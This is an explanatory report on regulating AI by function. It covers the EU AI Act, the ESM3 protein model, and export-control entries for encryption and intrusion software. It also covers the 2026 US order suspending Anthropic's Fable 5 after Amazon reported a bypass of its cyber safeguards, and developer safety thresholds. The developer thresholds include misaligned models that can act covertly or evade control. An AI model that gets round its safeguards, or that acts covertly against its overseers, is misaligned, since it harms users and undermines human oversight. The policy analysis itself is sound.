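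One of the new rules applies regardless of a system's declared purpose. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. The ban covers systems intended for this, and any other system that lacks reasonable safeguards and for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result. Providers may still develop the underlying technical ability, but they must restrict this one function, for example by cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse or filtering its output. The rest of the product can stay the same.

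This is the closest the Act comes to regulating a single function of a general chatbot. The banned output is close to the kind that Curl and Rozenshtein would stop early because it takes little context to recognise. It would be difficult to apply a similar rule to the patient or the campaigner, whose cases depend more on context. The Act's older ban on manipulative techniques also covers outputs that are harder to recognise without context.

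### ESM3, a model that fits neither layer

A model can be dangerous without being general. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a family of models that the company EvolutionaryScale developed for designing proteins. ESM3 works with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and biological function. Users supply what they know, and the model fills in the gaps. A researcher can describe a function, get back a candidate protein and refine it over many rounds on a computer before making anything in a laboratory.

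The family has models with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters (also called weights). Anyone can download a version of the smallest, but EvolutionaryScale offers the other two only through its own servers, with safety filters.

Qureshi and colleagues judge the danger using a chain of seven steps, from forming the intention to attack to releasing a biological agent. They conclude that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier: design, building, learning from tests, and weaponisation. An attacker has to succeed at every step, so small gains multiply. With a 50% chance at each step, an attacker would succeed 0.5⁷ of the time, or 0.8%. Raising four of the chances to 60% would about double that, to 0.6⁴ × 0.5³, or 1.6%. But if the attacker has almost no chance of getting a laboratory and materials, better software adds little to the overall chance of success.

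Qureshi and colleagues rated the steps from ESM3's documentation, without running experiments, and describe the ratings as subjective. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that current biological tools were unlikely to add much to real-world risk. The evidence supports concern about models of this kind more than a firm estimate of ESM3's risk.

To count as general-purpose under the Act, a model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but the Act doesn't define either phrase. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, suggests that models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision (without human labels). This supports including ESM3. The next recital gives text, audio, images and video as its examples, which weighs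 against including it.

ESM3 does not meet the indicative test for general-purpose models in the Commission's 2025 guidelines. The test requires more than 10²³ operations of training and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission reasons that language allows a model to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It gives models for chess, weather and physical systems as examples that are not general-purpose. ESM3 fails the second requirement because its "language" is the alphabet of amino acids.

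Qureshi and colleagues consider the compute part satisfied because they put even the smallest version at 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations. That figure seems to be for the largest version. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of training data. Applied to the 771 billion tokens they report, this rule gives about 4.5 × 10²³ operations for 98 billion parameters but only about 6.5 × 10²¹ for 1.4 billion. The freely available version, which worries them most, may therefore fail both parts of the test.

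A model has to be general-purpose before it can enter the systemic-risk tier. The Act names biological sequences among the kinds of input and output that the Commission should consider when it designates a model, and its recitals mention lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk. Yet a model that handles only biological sequences can't be designated. The Act's rules on uses don't cover it either, since Annex III has no entry for protein design. Qureshi and colleagues think the same gap could apply to other protein models, such as AlphaFold and RFdiffusion.

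They propose three remedies. The Commission could read "generality" more broadly, accept ESM3 as general-purpose and then designate it. They consider this the easiest step in the short term. The Commission could also rewrite its guidelines, without anyone else's approval, so that a model that performs many tasks within one specialised field qualifies as general-purpose. Or lawmakers could amend the Act to let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general.

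The amendment would take longest, but it fits the problem best. The Commission's reading of "general-purpose" is natural, and stretching it to cover a protein model would also bring in harmless specialised models. The mistake is making generality a condition for the systemic-risk tier, when the tier is meant for models with dangerous abilities. Even with the amendment, designation would come late for the open version of ESM3, because the usual safeguard is to restrict who can use a model, and people who have already downloaded the weights can keep running them.

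Qureshi and colleagues also look beyond the Act to the EU's export controls on dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and weapons uses. The controls cover some biotechnology but don't list the weights of biological models. Adding those weights would subject a model like ESM3 to the controls without anyone having to decide whether it is general, but only when someone exports it from the EU.

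## What do export control lists show about classifying software by function?

Qureshi and colleagues suggest adding the weights of biological models to an export control list, which would bring them under a system that has sorted software by function since the 1990s. Export control law is meant to keep goods, software and technical knowledge away from foreign armies, weapons programmes and spies, so export officials consider what somebody abroad could do with a product. The law isn't meant to protect the product's user, so officials have no interest in whether a chatbot gives good advice about chest pain.

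### How a list entry works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, maintains the Commerce Control List of dual-use items. Many of its entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their controls on conventional arms and dual-use items. In 2021, for example, BIS issued a rule, *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions*, that revised its entries to match what the members had decided in 2019. The EU copies the members' decisions into Annex I of its dual-use regulation, and most of its entry numbers match those on the US list.

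Each entry has a code, such as 4D004, where the 4 stands for computers and the D for software. An A in place of the D would mean equipment, and an E would mean technology, which in export law is the know-how needed to develop, make or use something.

Where possible, an entry describes an item by properties an exporter can measure. For example, *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, applies national security controls to shotguns with barrels shorter than 18 inches but not to longer ones. The entry also gives the reasons for control. An exporter checks these against a chart of countries to see whether a shipment needs a licence, so the same shotgun might need one for one country but not for another.

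Many items are hard to define by a measurement, so the list often covers things that are "specially designed" for a listed purpose. An item meets this test if its development gave it properties that are peculiarly responsible for the performance or function in the entry. Parts and software for use with a listed item can also meet it. There are several exceptions, including one for parts and software that a company developed for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind. A barrel made for a listed rifle is specially designed, but an ordinary screw that fits the rifle isn't.

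Anything subject to US export law that no entry on the control list describes goes into a residual class called EAR99, which includes BB guns, paintball guns and most consumer goods. Companies can usually export these items without a licence.

Exporters can't always tell from a control list whether they need a licence, because catch-all controls apply to end uses and end users whatever the item is. Even an unlisted item needs a licence if it is going to certain weapons programmes or military intelligence agencies. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence.

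The list also has a rule for bundles. A repair kit of firearm parts takes the classification of its most restricted part. This is the highest-class rule from the worked example, which EU device law also applies to a single device with several functions.

### Encryption and the primary function

Encryption was once mainly a military concern, but phones, browsers and payment terminals now all use it. The encryption entry for equipment, 5A002, starts with products that keep data confidential using a symmetric key longer than 56 bits (or the equivalent). That describes nearly every modern device that connects to the internet, so a rule covering all of them would be unworkable.

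BIS therefore releases many products according to what they are mainly for. It did this at first with an exemption called Note 4. *Identifying Encryption Items*, an archived page of guidance, explains that the note released many items in which encryption was ancillary to the primary function. BIS later moved the note into the entry and restated it in positive terms without changing its scope. A product now stays under control if its primary function is one of these:

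- information security
- digital communication or networking
- computing, or storing or processing information.

A product with some other primary function can still be under control if it contains equipment or software that BIS would control by itself.

BIS's *5A002 a.1-a.5* describes an item's primary function as its obvious or main purpose, not one that supports other functions. The 5A002 entry excludes a vending machine that sends an encrypted message when it runs out of soda, because the machine's purpose is selling drinks. It excludes a child's laptop that connects only to a literacy site but covers an ordinary laptop, whose main function is general-purpose computing. It covers a chat app but excludes an app that lets a garage and its customers exchange encrypted messages about a car repair, because that app communicates only in the context of the repair.

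BIS also lists whole fields that fall outside the entry, including diagnostic medical applications and tools for modelling public opinion. It counts penetration testing (attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weak points) as information security. So if the patient, the programmer and the campaigner each had a separate specialised product, this entry would cover the programmer's tool for testing the security of login pages, but not the diagnostic app or the campaign's polling model.

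A general chatbot has no obvious main purpose. BIS's closest example is the ordinary laptop, which the agency describes as serving multiple applications with a general set of features. If the chatbot is treated the same way, its software has information processing as its primary function and stays within the entry, while a narrower product built on the same model falls outside it. Under this test, being general-purpose therefore counts as a controlled function in its own right. That makes some sense for encryption, because a general-purpose computer can run any encryption program its owner installs.

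The practical burden is small because the list also exempts products that anyone can buy off the shelf. In BIS's examples, this exemption moves a mobile phone and a web browser from 5A002 to a class with much lighter controls, and it would probably do the same for a chatbot app. The test covers only the encryption inside the product, so a model's ability to write encryption code for somebody else does not affect the classification.

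### Software that makes intrusion software

The entries for hacking tools, which the Wassenaar countries agreed to control in 2013, are closer to what people fear from a coding model. According to the law firm note *Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools*, US rules count software as "intrusion software" only if its maker built or adapted it specifically to slip past monitoring tools or to get around the protections on a device. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program carries out outside instructions.

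Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2022) explains that 4A005 covers equipment, and 4D004 covers software, "specially designed" or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software. Entry 4E001.c covers the technology for developing intrusion software. None of these entries covers intrusion software itself. The obvious target is a company selling a platform that builds spyware and plants it on phones.

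It took the US more than eight years to bring these controls into force. The Commerce Department's first proposal, published in the Federal Register in 2015, would have covered products for the "operation" of intrusion software or for "communication with" it, and required a licence for every destination except Canada. Security researchers objected that this would hamper ordinary defensive work, since people who defend networks also write and share attack code. The Wassenaar countries narrowed the text, and the US rule that took effect in March 2022 exempts software that only provides authorised updates. Its technology controls also exempt disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. So even for a list of specialised hacking tools, officials had trouble writing a functional description that covered attackers' tools without restricting defensive work.

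### Where a coding assistant lands

If a company exports a general coding assistant as a program that customers run on their own computers, the assistant's status under 4D004 depends less on what it can do than on what its developer designed it to do. The skill used to repair login pages also helps to attack them, so it is hard to call any of the assistant's properties peculiarly responsible for generating intrusion software. The exemption for general-purpose development also favors releasing the assistant from control. As the rules are written, 4D004 probably does not cover the general assistant, though BIS might take a different view of a model with exceptional hacking skill.

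The words "or modified" could bring a general-purpose model back under the entry. If a company retrained the model's weights on attack code and sold the result as a tool for building intrusion software, the new product would fit the entry well.

| Product | Encryption entries | Intrusion software entries |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic app | Outside, because its primary function is medical | Outside |
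| General coding assistant | Probably inside, like an ordinary laptop, then released to lighter controls as a mass-market product | Probably outside, because its developer designed it for code in general |
| Penetration-testing tool built on the same weights | Inside, because its primary function is information security | Inside if its maker designed or modified it to generate, control or deliver intrusion software |

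The item in the last row can fall under both sets of entries, and BIS's *Cybersecurity Items EAR FAQs* (2022) covers that overlap in a group of questions. The middle row shows the main weakness of classifying by design. The assistant may be better at writing attacks than many of the specialised tools on the list, but it falls outside the entry because it also does many other things well.

Classifying the answers separately might close part of this gap. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If the assistant explains to someone abroad how to build intrusion software, the explanation might be a controlled export even though the assistant isn't. Controlling answers this way would be about as close as export law could get to classifying by function. The company would have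 to recognise such answers as the model produced them and know who was receiving each one.

### An entry for whole models

In January 2025, BIS tried a different approach with its AI Diffusion Rule, which added an entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The entry excluded open models, whose weights had been published, and closed models less powerful than the best open one. Exporters would have needed a licence for any destination, with an exception for companies based in certain allied countries.

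Entry 4E091 did not depend on function, so it was open to Wang and colleagues' objection that a compute threshold can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. But it was about as easy to apply as the shotgun rule, because developers know roughly how much computation they have used.

The E in the code marks the weights as technology rather than software. That fits their role as stored know-how, but it also gives reason to doubt that a software entry like 4D004 could ever cover weights alone.

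Companies never had to comply with 4E091. On May 13, 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that Commerce therefore probably had no entry for model weights to rely on when it decided to stop the export of two models a year later.

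### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. On the same day, it gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence.

The reported trigger was a warning from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies contacted the administration that night or the next morning. Anthropic's *Statement on the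 US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered exports, re-exports, transfers within a country and "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company didn't comply.

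#### Did the government give reasons?

Accounts of the letter differ. Bloomberg, in a report carried by News Times, said that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, though he cited laws on technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use. Freifeld, who saw a copy for Reuters, reported that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. These accounts are compatible if Lutnick named a type of risk without giving the facts behind it.

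Accounts of the hours before the letter conflict more sharply. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. Officials told Axios that they had spent hours that day trying to persuade the company to pull the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

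Anthropic agrees that conversations about the bypass took place. It says the government provided only verbal evidence, and that company officials argued during the calls that the finding was simple, that other models could match it, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. So by Friday evening each side knew roughly what worried the other, but they disagreed about how serious the bypass was.

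The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company. An earlier dispute may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and the government had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with that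 dispute.

In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, gave the government's fullest public explanation of the order at a congressional hearing. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. He also confirmed that the order hadn't gone through a review by other agencies, and said an "is informed" letter doesn't require one.

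#### The legal basis

Lutnick used the catch-all controls rather than the control list. His letter was an "is informed" notice under section 744.22 of the export regulations, which concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

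The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this was a poor fit. The section is about particular countries, but the order covered foreign nationals everywhere. A more basic question is whether using a model exports anything, since a user sends a message and gets a reply without ever seeing the weights or the code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as releasing it.

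The government's best reply is that access to a model might slowly give away what its weights contain through distillation, in which someone asks the model huge numbers of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering a finished program, which is also laborious and which the deemed export rules don't treat as a release of source code. Rozenshtein finds the use of export law at least plausible on its face, but thinks it far from clear that remote use is an export. He notes that the House of Representatives felt the need to pass a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access.

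If 4E091 had still been in force, it would have restricted the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable 5, so ordinary users abroad would have noticed no change. The June order restricted use of the model much more than a rule that classified whole models by their weights would have, although the government's concern was narrower.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office, he and three colleagues from both parties asked Lutnick twelve questions. They wanted to know what facts supported the finding of risk, and whether the worrying ability was unique to one model or also present in others still on sale. One of the four was Jay Obernolte, whose draft bill would stop states from regulating AI development. On June 23 the company Legion Legaltech sued, arguing that cloud access to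 a model isn't a release of technology. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

#### What users lost

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The company described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Even if Anthropic could have checked its customers' nationality, its own foreign employees would have lost access.

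The loss of access also affected products that other companies had built on the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised clients to look for internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents that might send requests to either model without anyone choosing it. Many could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or another older Anthropic model, which stayed available, but the firm warned that a replacement might need to be validated first. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5.

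The restrictions also hurt people who defend computer networks. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

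#### How the controls ended

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, but kept Fable 5 restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

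The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This is normal in export control, where officials approve a combination of an item and a user, though it looks odd if the danger lies in what a model can do. Commerce could name the organisations that would get Mythos 5, which it couldn't do for a product open to the public.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. As The Jerusalem Post reported in *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Lutnick wrote in his letter, which Reuters saw, that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

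Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's new safeguard classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with computing power for testing them.

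### One worrying function, a whole model stopped

The government objected to one of Fable 5's functions, finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, but the order stopped all of them. A patient in Ohio who used the model to ask about her chest lost access because a hacker in another country might misuse it, as did the programmer and the campaigner. In effect, Commerce applied the rule for repair kits and classified the whole model by its most worrying function.

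Export law made it hard to write a narrower order. The control list classifies software by function, but its intrusion software entries probably don't cover a general model, and no other entry described this one. That left the catch-all controls, which require a licence for a whole item, so every function of the model was restricted. Lutnick could perhaps have required a licence only for answers that enable cyberattacks, as Rozenshtein's reading of "technology" suggests.

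The government could reply that an order restricting one function would have been useless. Fable 5 was safe for general release only because its safeguards kept the public from using the dangerous function, and Amazon had just reported a way around them. Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. If he was right, such an order would have depended on safeguards that had already failed, and only switching off the whole model was sure to work that night.

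The argument depends on how much the bypass exposed, and the public evidence suggests it exposed little. Anthropic reported that other models, including several weaker ones, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated attack. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but Moussouris reached a similar view of the report, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers judged both the old and new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong. The government has not published the evaluation that Kessler mentioned. Based on what is known, the order was out of proportion to the flaw, though secret evidence about access from China could change that.

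The remedy was much narrower than the order. Anthropic changed the classifier for one kind of request, which gave the programmer more false alarms but left the patient's and campaigner's uses unchanged. The remedy came 18 days after the order, partly because there was no agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first of these.

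An administration official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set, and that any model reaching it would have to go through the government before release. The bar is a level of ability in one function, with no published number, but the whole model has to wait for approval. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't cooperate.

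## How do AI developers' own safety policies divide risk by capability?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, unlike the US government, have published the levels of dangerous capability at which they will act on their own models. Each company's policy lists a few risk domains, such as biological weapons, and sets capability thresholds within them. When a model crosses a threshold, the policy calls for stronger safeguards. The domains cover the worst things a model could do or help someone do, so they have little to do with everyday uses such as asking about chest pain or coding a login page.

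### Three lists of dangers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has four thresholds. Two of them, CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and to use it. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

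The third threshold covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, meaning systems that could do lasting damage if they acted against their developer's wishes. The fourth covers automated research that could upset the global balance of power. Anthropic gives energy, robotics and weapons as example fields, but for now it tests only for automated AI research, which is easier to assess and could speed up all the other dangers.

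OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, meaning help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets Critical Capability Levels. In the previous version, from September 2025, a model reached the first level for weapons of mass destruction if its help to attackers with low to medium resources would add to expected harm "at severe scale". Of the three definitions, this is the closest to the EU AI Act's idea of risk, because expected harm combines probability with severity. It is also the hardest to test, because it requires an estimate of how many attackers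 would try.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | High and Critical | Included, with nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold in this policy | High and Critical | Included |
| AI that speeds up AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Included |
| Misalignment | One threshold | No category of its own | Merged with AI research in 2026 |
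| Manipulation | No threshold in this policy | Handled outside the framework | Included |

The companies test for these abilities in similar ways, using automated tests and red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations, meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level, followed by a broader judgement about whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

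The gap in Anthropic's column matters because hacking ability was the reason for the government's June order. Anthropic tests for hacking ability and restricts it, but under arrangements separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to partners working on defensive cybersecurity because of the model's hacking ability, although the policy didn't require this (*System Card*, 2026).

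### Which safeguards cover one domain and which cover the model

Some consequences of crossing a threshold apply to only one domain. For a CB-1 model, Anthropic runs safeguard classifiers on dangerous biology and chemistry requests, exempts some trusted users, and pays outsiders to find jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards). These measures should barely affect unrelated requests, such as writing a poem. Safeguards can also change in one domain and not another. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) describes the first Sonnet model with cyber safeguards like those on the company's most capable models, while its biology safeguards were unchanged.

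Protecting the weights is different, because a thief who takes them gets every ability at once. If each domain *d* calls for a certain level of security, the weights of model *m* need the highest of them:

security(*m*) = max over *d* of required security(*m*, *d*)

RAND, a US research institute, grades the security of model weights from 1 to 5 by the strength of the attacker it should stop. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind recommended level 2 for a model that could help with weapons of mass destruction and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. A model with both capabilities would need level 4, even though its weapons capability alone would call for only level 2. This applies the highest-class rule from the worked example to a single duty, securing the weights.

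Some consequences of crossing a capability threshold apply to the whole company. If a model crosses Anthropic's automated research threshold, the company plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and attempt unusually ambitious security projects. Ball and Ramakrishnan would want duties like these to fall on the developer from the start.

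Delaying a model affects all its functions, and Anthropic has weakened its commitment to such delays. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It now promises to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. Both promises apply only to models that cross the automated research threshold. Reaching CB-1 or CB-2 no longer commits Anthropic to a delay, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

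Other companies have made similar promises. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that eight set conditions for halting development. OpenAI is one of the eight, but its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

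OpenAI also ties different safeguards to different domains. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, explains that a High rating in biology triggers security controls and, for a public release, safeguards against misuse. Only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. That question became urgent on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing. By November OpenAI was selling models under that name.

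### Claude Mythos 5.1, domain by domain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, shows that one set of weights can get different ratings in different domains. Fable is the public version and Mythos has looser safeguards, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Domain | Anthropic's judgement | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Treated as reached | Above the company's mark on two long virology tasks |
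| New chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Not reached | Few new ideas, poor strategic judgement, errors that only experts catch |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Applies | Heavy reliance on the model, access to sensitive assets and some ability to act covertly |
| Automated AI research | Not reached | No sustained doubling of progress due to AI, and far from replacing researchers |
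| Harmful manipulation | Inconclusive | A score in the range of concern, but against simulated people |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold in the policy | The strongest results of any model Anthropic had released |

The system card assesses manipulation against a tier from a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU.

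For CB-1, Anthropic used tests it had developed for earlier models. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the virology tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. On questions about virology images it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. In another test it had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. It met all five criteria for one virus out of ten. Anthropic doubts that this test predicts success in a laboratory and plans to drop it.

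These results don't prove that a science graduate could build a weapon. Anthropic says it can't be fully confident that the model passes CB-1, so it applies the safeguards as a precaution. Several scores came from an earlier version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is.

CB-2 was a closer decision. Experts in biology and chemistry tried to plan attacks with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights like those a world-leading expert might offer. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The experts also found that some doses and yields were guesses and some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more. The model defended weak plans until someone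 challenged it, so it helps a specialist more than a beginner.

In another exercise, five biologists with PhDs were each paired with an expert in using language models and given 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the best team without one beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists had largely closed the gap in expertise. This is some evidence that the model can replace specialists, which is the capability CB-2 covers, although a plant pathologist with a PhD isn't one of the world's leading weapons experts.

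Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the CB-2 threshold had not been reached, and kept the wider biology restrictions it had already put on Fable 5. Biologists using the public version therefore already faced limits on dual-use research, regardless of the CB-2 decision.

### The next two models

Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, which its *System Card* (2026) treats as CB-1 but not CB-2. The model performed much like Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Anthropic gave it the same expanded biology safeguards.

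In November the company also kept Claude Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. Teams using the model wrote research plans in 16 hours. Graders estimated that these would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for plans written with Opus 5.5. However, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but says that Anthropic should explain what score would have crossed the threshold. He calls such judgements "a function of vibes" and doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

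Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about automated research. He cites a METR estimate, published days earlier, that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and perhaps by as much as three. Anthropic's threshold requires either a model that can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the rate of AI progress that AI plausibly caused. METR's 1.9 and Anthropic's doubling may measure different things. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If AI doubled only the rate of algorithmic progress, the gain would be 3 × 9 = 27, which is one and a half normal years of progress and well short of the threshold.

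Anthropic also changed the rule in July, specifying that the threshold isn't crossed if progress stays constant or slows, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The company says the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, not a steady trend. The definition is sensible for that purpose, but it means a shortage of chips could slow progress enough to keep the threshold from being crossed even if AI were contributing a lot. Anthropic adopted this definition when its models were already doing much of its research work.

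### Catastrophic harm in California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, turns parts of these company policies into law. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous models. They can choose the thresholds, but the law defines the catastrophe they have to guard against. It is an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, and in which a model does one of the following:

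- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

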